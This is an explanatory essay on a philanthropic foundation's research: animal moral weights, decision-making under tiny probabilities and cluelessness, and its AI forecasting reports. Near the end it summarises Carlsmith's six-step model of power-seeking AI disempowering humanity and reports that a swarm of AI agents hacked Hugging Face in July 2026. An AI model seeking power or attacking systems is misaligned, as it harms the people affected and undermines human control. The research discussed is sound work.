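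Because nobody can measure the intensity of a chicken's pain directly, the researchers started from theories about what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping an animal learn or choose between options. They searched the literature on 11 farmed species for about 100 traits that those functions might involve. They then fed the results into several models and ran simulations to get a range of estimates for each species. Finally, they adjusted for the chance that some animals experience time faster than humans do, and for the chance that the species is not sentient.

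| | Median welfare range (human = 1) | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

Unlike Muehlhauser's ranges, these figures already include doubt about sentience. Rethink was also less doubtful than he was. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, which sets out the technical details, puts the average probability of sentience at 88% for chickens and 45% for fruit flies.

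The median of 0.332 compares how intense a chicken's and a human's experiences can be at one moment. It does not mean that three chickens are worth one person, since a human lives much longer. To use it, a funder also has to estimate how far a reform moves an animal within its range. In Rethink's illustration, a caged hen is halfway down the negative half of her range and a hen in a cage-free barn is a quarter of the way down, so moving to the barn gains her 25% of that half. If the positive and negative halves are the same size, a hen with a welfare range of 0.332 gains 0.332 × 0.25 = 0.083 of a healthy human year for each year she spends out of the cage. About 12 hens would have to spend a year out of their cages to match one healthy human year. At the 5th percentile of the welfare range estimate, it would take 2,000 hens, and at the 95th, about 5.

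The project assumes hedonism, the view that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences. It also assumes that equal amounts of welfare count equally whatever the species. Rethink argues that dropping hedonism would reduce the animal figures by at most about two-thirds, because pleasure and pain matter a great deal on most other theories too. The team found some results implausible, such as bees, at 0.071, scoring higher than salmon, but kept that ranking because any correction would have been arbitrary.

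### The choice of unit again

The most damaging criticism of how Rethink combined rival theories came from Carl Shulman, a researcher who had commented on Muehlhauser's report. He thinks moral weight might grow with the amount of processing in a brain. Suppose a chicken's welfare range is equally likely to be 1/3 of a human's or about 1/389, the ratio of their neuron counts. If the human is the unit, a chicken is worth on average (1/3 + 1/389) ÷ 2, or about a sixth of a human. Using the chicken as the unit instead makes a human worth (3 + 389) ÷ 2 = 196 chickens. Rethink used the human unit, which makes any theory that favours big brains almost irrelevant to the average. Shulman concluded that the method had largely determined the result in advance.

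Bob Fischer, who worked on the project, replied that theories can also imply the opposite. A smarter animal may need less intense pain to keep it out of danger, so more neurons could mean weaker feelings. He accepted that the problem deserved another look and that the gap between very large and very small animals might be a few orders of magnitude, though perhaps not five or six. *Welfare and moral weights*, a series of posts on the EA Forum, defends the human unit by arguing that we value welfare because we know our own, so we should measure other animals' welfare against it. This is the principle that Karnofsky could not find in 2018, but it works only if we are more certain of the value of human experience than of the value of a chicken's. A believer in Shulman's theory could say that we don't know how much our own experience is worth until we know what produces it.

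The choice between welfare ranges and neuron counts matters most for the smallest animals. Rethink Priorities (2024) estimates that farmers raise and slaughter about 440 billion shrimp a year. Ignoring how briefly they live, those shrimp matter as much as 13.6 billion people if each has a welfare range of 0.031, or as much as 440,000 people if they count in proportion to their neurons, at roughly a millionth of a human each.

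### The argument over the animal budget

In November 2023 a critic on the EA Forum used Rethink's figures to argue that Open Philanthropy should gradually move most of its near-termist funding to animal welfare. On those figures, cage-free campaigns were about 1,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. The critic argued that a funder could reject the conclusion only by holding extreme views, because animal welfare would still be the better use of money even if pleasure and pain were 1% of what matters, or if a human's welfare counted 100 times as much as the same welfare in an animal.

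Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's global health and wellbeing grantmaking, replied that the foundation's own estimates put the gap within a factor of ten, which she considered within the margin of error. The best cage-free campaigns had already received funding, so the next dollar would do about a fifth as much good as the average one. The foundation also used lower moral weights than Rethink's, based partly on Muehlhauser's work, and did not accept that suffering outweighs happiness by as much as the critic's figures implied. She calculated that the 1,000-fold claim made less than one hen-year of reform worth as much as a year of human life. In Rethink's illustration, which assumes cages are less harmful, the equivalent is about 12 hen-years.

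Oehlsen's figure of one-fifth reduces the 1,000 to 200. The lower weights and the milder view of suffering must together reduce it by at least another factor of 20 to bring it below ten. The foundation published no figure for either, so outsiders could not check the most important part of the reply. Oehlsen did not say outright that animals came out ahead, but the reply seems to imply a gap of up to tenfold in their favour.

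Doubts about Rethink's weights do not necessarily justify the existing budget. *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin* (2024), the critic's follow-up, notes that Shulman himself still favoured animal welfare for the next dollar because so few donors fund it. Weighing chickens by neuron count alone would cut Rethink's figure about 130-fold and reduce the ratio from 1,000 to about 8. Adding Oehlsen's correction for weaker opportunities lowers it to about 1.5, too close to 1 to settle which cause should get the next dollar.

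But the foundation kept animals and humans in separate buckets, so it had not used such comparisons to set its animal budget. Oehlsen said it had not decided whether the last dollar spent from each bucket should do equal good. If it decided yes, and the difference in good done was large, she expected the allocation to change slowly, with plenty of notice for staff.

Farm animal welfare had a substantial budget from early on. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* puts farm animal grants for 2017 at about $20 million, the same as for criminal justice reform. Much of the money went to campaigns abroad, because those in the United States had already won pledges from all of the top 25 grocers. In January 2018 the foundation did not expect to shrink the programme. By the critic's count, animals had received an average of 17% of near-termist funding each year, while Rethink's weights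 seemed to imply that they should receive a majority.

Coefficient Giving still treats its animal-inclusive worldview separately from human health, so it can fund both without settling on a moral weight for chickens. Research on moral weights continues elsewhere. *The Acuity Problem*, an EA Forum post of August 2026, questions whether the number of intensity levels an animal can experience shows how intensely it can feel. If it does not, researchers could know exactly how many grades of pain a shrimp can tell apart and still not know how much the worst of them hurts.

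## Uncertain beliefs, worldview investigations and the priority of AI risk

A funder who cannot tell how much a shrimp suffers still has to decide whether to help it. Muehlhauser wanted to know whether such decisions should follow the same rule as a bet on a coin. Muehlhauser gave five examples to show how much uncertainty can vary:

- A coin that he knows to be fair has a 50% chance of landing heads.
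- His friend Matt has a 50% chance of coming to Friday's party, going by how often Matt has come to similar ones. A phone call could improve the estimate.
- Transformative AI has at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. This estimate came from many kinds of evidence plus gut feeling, and he knew of nothing he could do to narrow it much.
- Chimpanzees have a more than 85% chance of being conscious. He would bet at those odds if someone could settle the bet, though he was unsure what he meant by "conscious" and barely knew which evidence was relevant.
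- A stranger asks for five dollars and promises to use magic powers, or contacts with aliens, to benefit trillions of beings. This is known as Pascal's mugging.

Expected value works well for the coin but gives an absurd answer for the stranger. Someone who is 99.99999% sure that the stranger's promise is false still gives it a one in 10 million chance of being true. If the promise is to help a trillion beings, handing over five dollars helps 100,000 of them in expectation. Greater confidence would solve the problem, but Muehlhauser doubted that anyone could justify it, since people have been badly wrong about the basic nature of reality before.

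He was fairly comfortable with the Bayesian view that the right set of probabilities can capture all relevant uncertainty. But he worried that in practice, people who simply ask themselves how likely something is may get a number that leaves out much of what they know. He thought this happened with AI timelines, animal consciousness and the mugging. A 10% probability of transformative AI does not show how easily a month's research could change it. Further thought about chimpanzees might change the question as well as the answer. And nobody can intuitively grasp the difference between one chance in 10 million and one in 10 trillion, though it determines whether the stranger's offer is worth 100,000 beings or a tenth of one.

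Karnofsky had proposed a partial remedy in a 2011 GiveWell post that Muehlhauser cites. He treated an estimate as a noisy measurement and adjusted it towards what similar projects usually achieve. Suppose the true values of projects follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of *X* has a typical error of *X*, so that larger estimates are less reliable. The adjusted estimate is then *X*/(1 + *X*²). An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 becomes 0.001, so the stranger gains nothing by promising more. But this result depends mostly on the bell curve, which treats enormous values as practically impossible from the start, an awkward assumption for a foundation that expects a few huge successes to justify many failures.

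### The devil's trades

Nick Beckstead, a philosopher on the foundation's staff, had worked on the same problem in his 2013 dissertation. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) develops one of its chapters. In the paper's example, you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. The next ticket gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies your expected years by 10 × 0.999 = 9.99, so each looks worth making. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and you die that night.

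Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for valuing gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. Under a reckless theory, it is worth giving up any certain good for a chance, however tiny, of a big enough gain. Under a timid theory, it is sometimes not worth accepting a slightly lower chance of a prize, however much larger the prize becomes. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. If a sensible theory has to avoid all three features, no single set of principles can handle all of Muehlhauser's cases.

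Maximising expected value is reckless unless there is a limit to how good an outcome can be. Reckless theories also tend to prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilisation that could build a utopia but spends nearly everything on research into infinite value, even though its members are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. A limit on value avoids this but creates other problems. For example, if the limit applies to the whole universe, the best choice today can depend on how much good has already happened in distant galaxies.

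Uncertainty about ethics makes recklessness harder to avoid. Suppose a funder is 99% confident in a theory that limits value and 1% confident in one that does not. If the funder maximises a weighted sum of the two, that sum has no limit either, so the funder is still reckless. Open Philanthropy's separate buckets prevent all the money from going to one worldview for this reason, although the problem can still arise inside the long-termist bucket.

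The case for working on AI risk can rest on much larger probabilities than the mugging does. Suppose there is a 10% chance of transformative AI, a 10% chance that it then leads to catastrophe, and a grant that removes a thousandth of the danger. The grant has one chance in 100,000 of preventing a catastrophe. That is small, but drivers wear seat belts even though the risk on any single trip is smaller. The argument becomes reckless only if the grant's chance of success is far smaller and the argument relies on an astronomical number of future lives to compensate.

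### Cluelessness and flow-through effects

Nobody knows whether the long-run effects of many ordinary grants are good or bad. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves separates a harmless version of this problem from a serious one. An example of the harmless version is helping an old lady across the road, which delays other people by a few seconds and so changes which children they conceive and much of later history. These effects will probably not cancel out. If each of a million independent effects is equally likely to be good or bad, the typical net result is about 1,000 times the size of one effect. But for every story in which helping her leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The expected long-run effects of helping and not helping are therefore equal, so a person deciding whether to help can ignore them.

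Muehlhauser had in mind the serious version, which Greaves calls "complex cluelessness". It arises when there are real reasons to expect good long-run effects, different reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is malaria nets. A child saved by a net may grow up to have children, but parents also tend to have fewer children when fewer die, so the later population could rise or fall. People also disagree about whether a larger population would be better.

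In a 2020 talk, Greaves called such results knock-on or flow-through effects, because they follow from the effect a donor intended. She distinguished them from side effects, which arise in other ways. For instance, foreign-funded clinics might make people less likely to demand healthcare from their own government. She thought effects on thousands of future generations would almost certainly outweigh the 60 or so years of life that the nets give one child.

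One way to represent this is with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the direct benefit of a donation is 1, while its later effects are worth anything from −5 to +5, depending on which reasonable probabilities the donor uses. The total then lies between −4 and +6. Under one rule Greaves considered, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better on every set of reasonable probabilities. Both donating and not donating are then permissible, so the rule doesn't help the donor choose. Greaves proposed this tentatively and accepted that the right response might be to settle on a best guess and maximise expected value.

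Her talk considers five responses:

- Donors could improve their estimates. GiveWell's 2012 analysis of nets counted little besides child deaths, and by 2020 it also covered stillbirths and insecticide resistance, but it still said almost nothing about later generations.
- They could give up on trying to do the most good.
- They could guess at everything that the analysis leaves out. Two donors with opposite guesses about population might then spend their money cancelling out each other's work.
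- They could ignore whatever they cannot estimate.
- They could choose projects with more predictable long-run effects, such as preventing human extinction. Greaves tentatively favoured this.

One commenter on the EA Forum replied that long-termist projects are hard to distinguish from failures like PlayPumps. These were roundabouts that pumped water as children played on them, and they turned out worse than the hand pumps they replaced. People discovered this by measuring the results, which is rarely possible for effects on the distant future.

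This objection applies to AI. Karnofsky reported that the foundation recommended $30 million for OpenAI in 2017. The grant might have made a leading AI developer more careful, or it might have helped speed up a dangerous race. There were reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, so the grant fits Greaves's description of complex cluelessness. Preventing extinction may be a clearer goal than changing the size of the population, but it can be just as hard to know which grants help.

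### From one probability to a research team

Muehlhauser had asked how to act on a belief such as the 10% chance of transformative AI, and the foundation's next big research project was to examine whether the belief was correct. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky announced a function called "worldview investigations" to identify debatable beliefs that drove the choice of causes, examine the arguments for and against them, and write up the results so that outsiders could criticise them. His example was the belief that transformative AI had a "nontrivial likelihood" of arriving by 2036. Beckstead led the work at first, and the foundation aimed to have fairly thorough write-ups of one or two key beliefs by 2020.

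Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined at the beginning of 2019 and later led the team, remembers its hypotheses being summarized as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." He explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that the team wanted thoughtful readers who did not trust the staff to still be able to follow their reasoning and either accept it or show where it went wrong. GiveWell's public analyses of malaria nets were a model.

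The work was much harder than expected. Karnofsky reports in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that most of the questions drew on several fields without matching the methods of any one. Researchers had to learn several literatures without becoming expert in any, and constantly had to decide what to examine only briefly. They started on several questions about AI risk but soon narrowed their work to whether transformative AI was reasonably likely within a couple of decades. After a year, they had three drafts but no finished report.

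The next review, Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, lists four published reports. In one of them, Carlsmith asked how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. He compared several methods, including counting the signals that pass between neurons and estimating the computing needed to do the job of a small part of the brain, such as the retina. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software.

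Ajeya Cotra used brain estimates of this kind to forecast when transformative AI would become affordable. A brain running at 10¹⁵ operations per second performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 32 years, which is one possible guide to how much computation training an AI requires. At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that all animal brains over the course of evolution performed about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to figures in between, then projected cheaper hardware, better algorithms and higher spending to reach a median date of about 2050.

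Tom Davidson deliberately ignored most of what anyone knew about AI. He treated each year since the field began in 1956 as a failed attempt to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any mental task a human can. If the chance of success in the first year was *f*, then after *n* failures the chance of success within *m* more years is

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1/*f* − 1).

If the chance of success in the first year was 1/2, then after 64 years without success by 2020, the chance of success by 2036 is 20%. Davidson thought 1/2 was far too high for such an ambitious technology. A first-year chance of 1/300, based on how often other ambitious research succeeds, gives 4%. His central estimate was higher, about 8%, because the field now does far more research in a year than it did in 1956. He found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

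David Roodman, who was not formally part of the team, fitted a model to estimates of world economic output since 10,000 BC. Growth has tended to speed up as the economy has grown. If each doubling of output takes half as long as the one before, and the first takes 100 years, then output becomes infinite after 200 years (100 + 50 + 25 and so on). In Roodman's model, the median date for output becoming infinite is 2047. Infinite output is impossible, so he took the result as a sign that growth could become very fast.

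The team then turned to how dangerous AI might be. Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI divides one route to catastrophe into six steps and estimates the probability of each, given that the earlier ones have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
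| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in highly damaging ways | 65% |
| Humanity as a whole loses power to them | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% the following year. Small changes to the steps can have that effect, since adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the result to 12%. Few people can tell by introspection whether they are 40% or 50% confident in such claims, so Muehlhauser's worry about introspection applies too. Still, separate steps let a critic identify where they disagree, which is much harder with a single overall guess.

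### Prizes for changing the funders' minds

Beckstead left to run the Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by the founders and staff of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022 he and his colleagues offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change their views on AI. They put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 at 20%. If it arrived by 2070, they estimated a 15% chance that loss of control over it would lead to an existential catastrophe. The contest ended when FTX collapsed in November and the fund's staff resigned.

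Open Philanthropy took up nearly the same questions in its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest and divided $225,000 among six entries. One of the two top prizes went to an essay about interest rates by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish. They argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, they would expect to be either much richer or dead. Either way they would have less reason to save, and real interest rates would be high. Since rates were not high, they concluded that either transformative AI was not close or the markets were badly wrong. Most of the winning entries argued that transformative AI would arrive later or pose less risk than the foundation's staff tended to expect.

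### Did the list make AI a priority?

Muehlhauser's work influenced how the foundation thought about these investigations. In the review for 2019, Karnofsky called Muehlhauser's patienthood report "the closest thing we have" to a finished investigation that outsiders could read. Carlsmith also sees it as an earlier, less official attempt at such an investigation. The post's example about transformative AI reappeared in the 2019 plan. By 2021 the team was also working on the value of a year of healthy life, a topic close to Muehlhauser's questions about comparing causes.

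The evidence that the list made AI a priority is much weaker. AI was already one of the foundation's focus areas when Muehlhauser wrote it. According to Karnofsky, AI received about $40 million in 2017, twice as much as either criminal justice reform or farm animal welfare. The 2019 plan does not mention the list. The plan's date of 2036 probably came from a May 2016 post in which Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance within 20 years, since 20 years from Muehlhauser's post would be 2037.

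Muehlhauser also did not ask when transformative AI would arrive. He used the topic to illustrate a question about method, which the team's forecasts left largely unanswered. Karnofsky's reviews for 2019 and 2020 do not credit any of the reports with changing the AI budget. The foundation chose AI first and then tried to justify the choice in public. The list and the investigations probably both came from discomfort about spending so much money on beliefs that the staff had not properly defended.

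### The forecasts and the money by late 2026

The 20 years in Muehlhauser's example run until March 2037, and a single outcome could hardly refute a claim of "at least 10%". AI progress since 2017 makes the figure look cautious. In 2022, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, and even that may be late. The evaluation group METR measures how long a software task can be before AI fails at it half the time. That length rose from seconds in 2020 to many hours by early 2026, when METR was running out of tasks hard enough to continue the measurements. In Coefficient Giving's letter for 2025, Berger wrote that people who expected artificial general intelligence soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. He had doubted his colleagues' focus on AI at first, and he attributes his change of mind to the pace of progress, not to their reports.

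The other hypotheses are harder to judge. World economic growth has not exploded as it does in Roodman's model, though the model's median date for this is still two decades away. Carlsmith wrote in November 2025 that AI had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future, and that no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith 2026) reports that a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the breach. Redwood, an AI safety group, had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. The incident makes the idea of AI acting against people's wishes less speculative, but it falls far short of the loss of human power in Carlsmith's fifth step.

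Berger told Smith that the early bets on AI had "aged really well", and said the original reasoning was that there was a low probability of a very big outcome. The bet on paying attention to AI has aged well, but faster progress in AI doesn't show whether the grants reduced the danger.

The team that made the forecasts wound down in the second half of 2025 because its members left for other jobs, not because managers closed it, according to a former research lead at the foundation who commented on the EA Forum. Davidson had gone to Forethought, a research group. Carlsmith works at Anthropic on the constitution that guides its Claude models, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith* profile. Cotra had moved into AI grantmaking and strategy, and now works at METR assessing the risk of losing control of AI, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra* profile.

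The foundation's grants for technical AI safety more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Those grants are only part of its AI giving, which Berger warned might not grow dramatically in 2026 because staff might spend time starting new organisations instead. He also listed rebuilding an AI research team as a possible priority for the year. The team would mainly turn other people's big-picture research into plans for grants.
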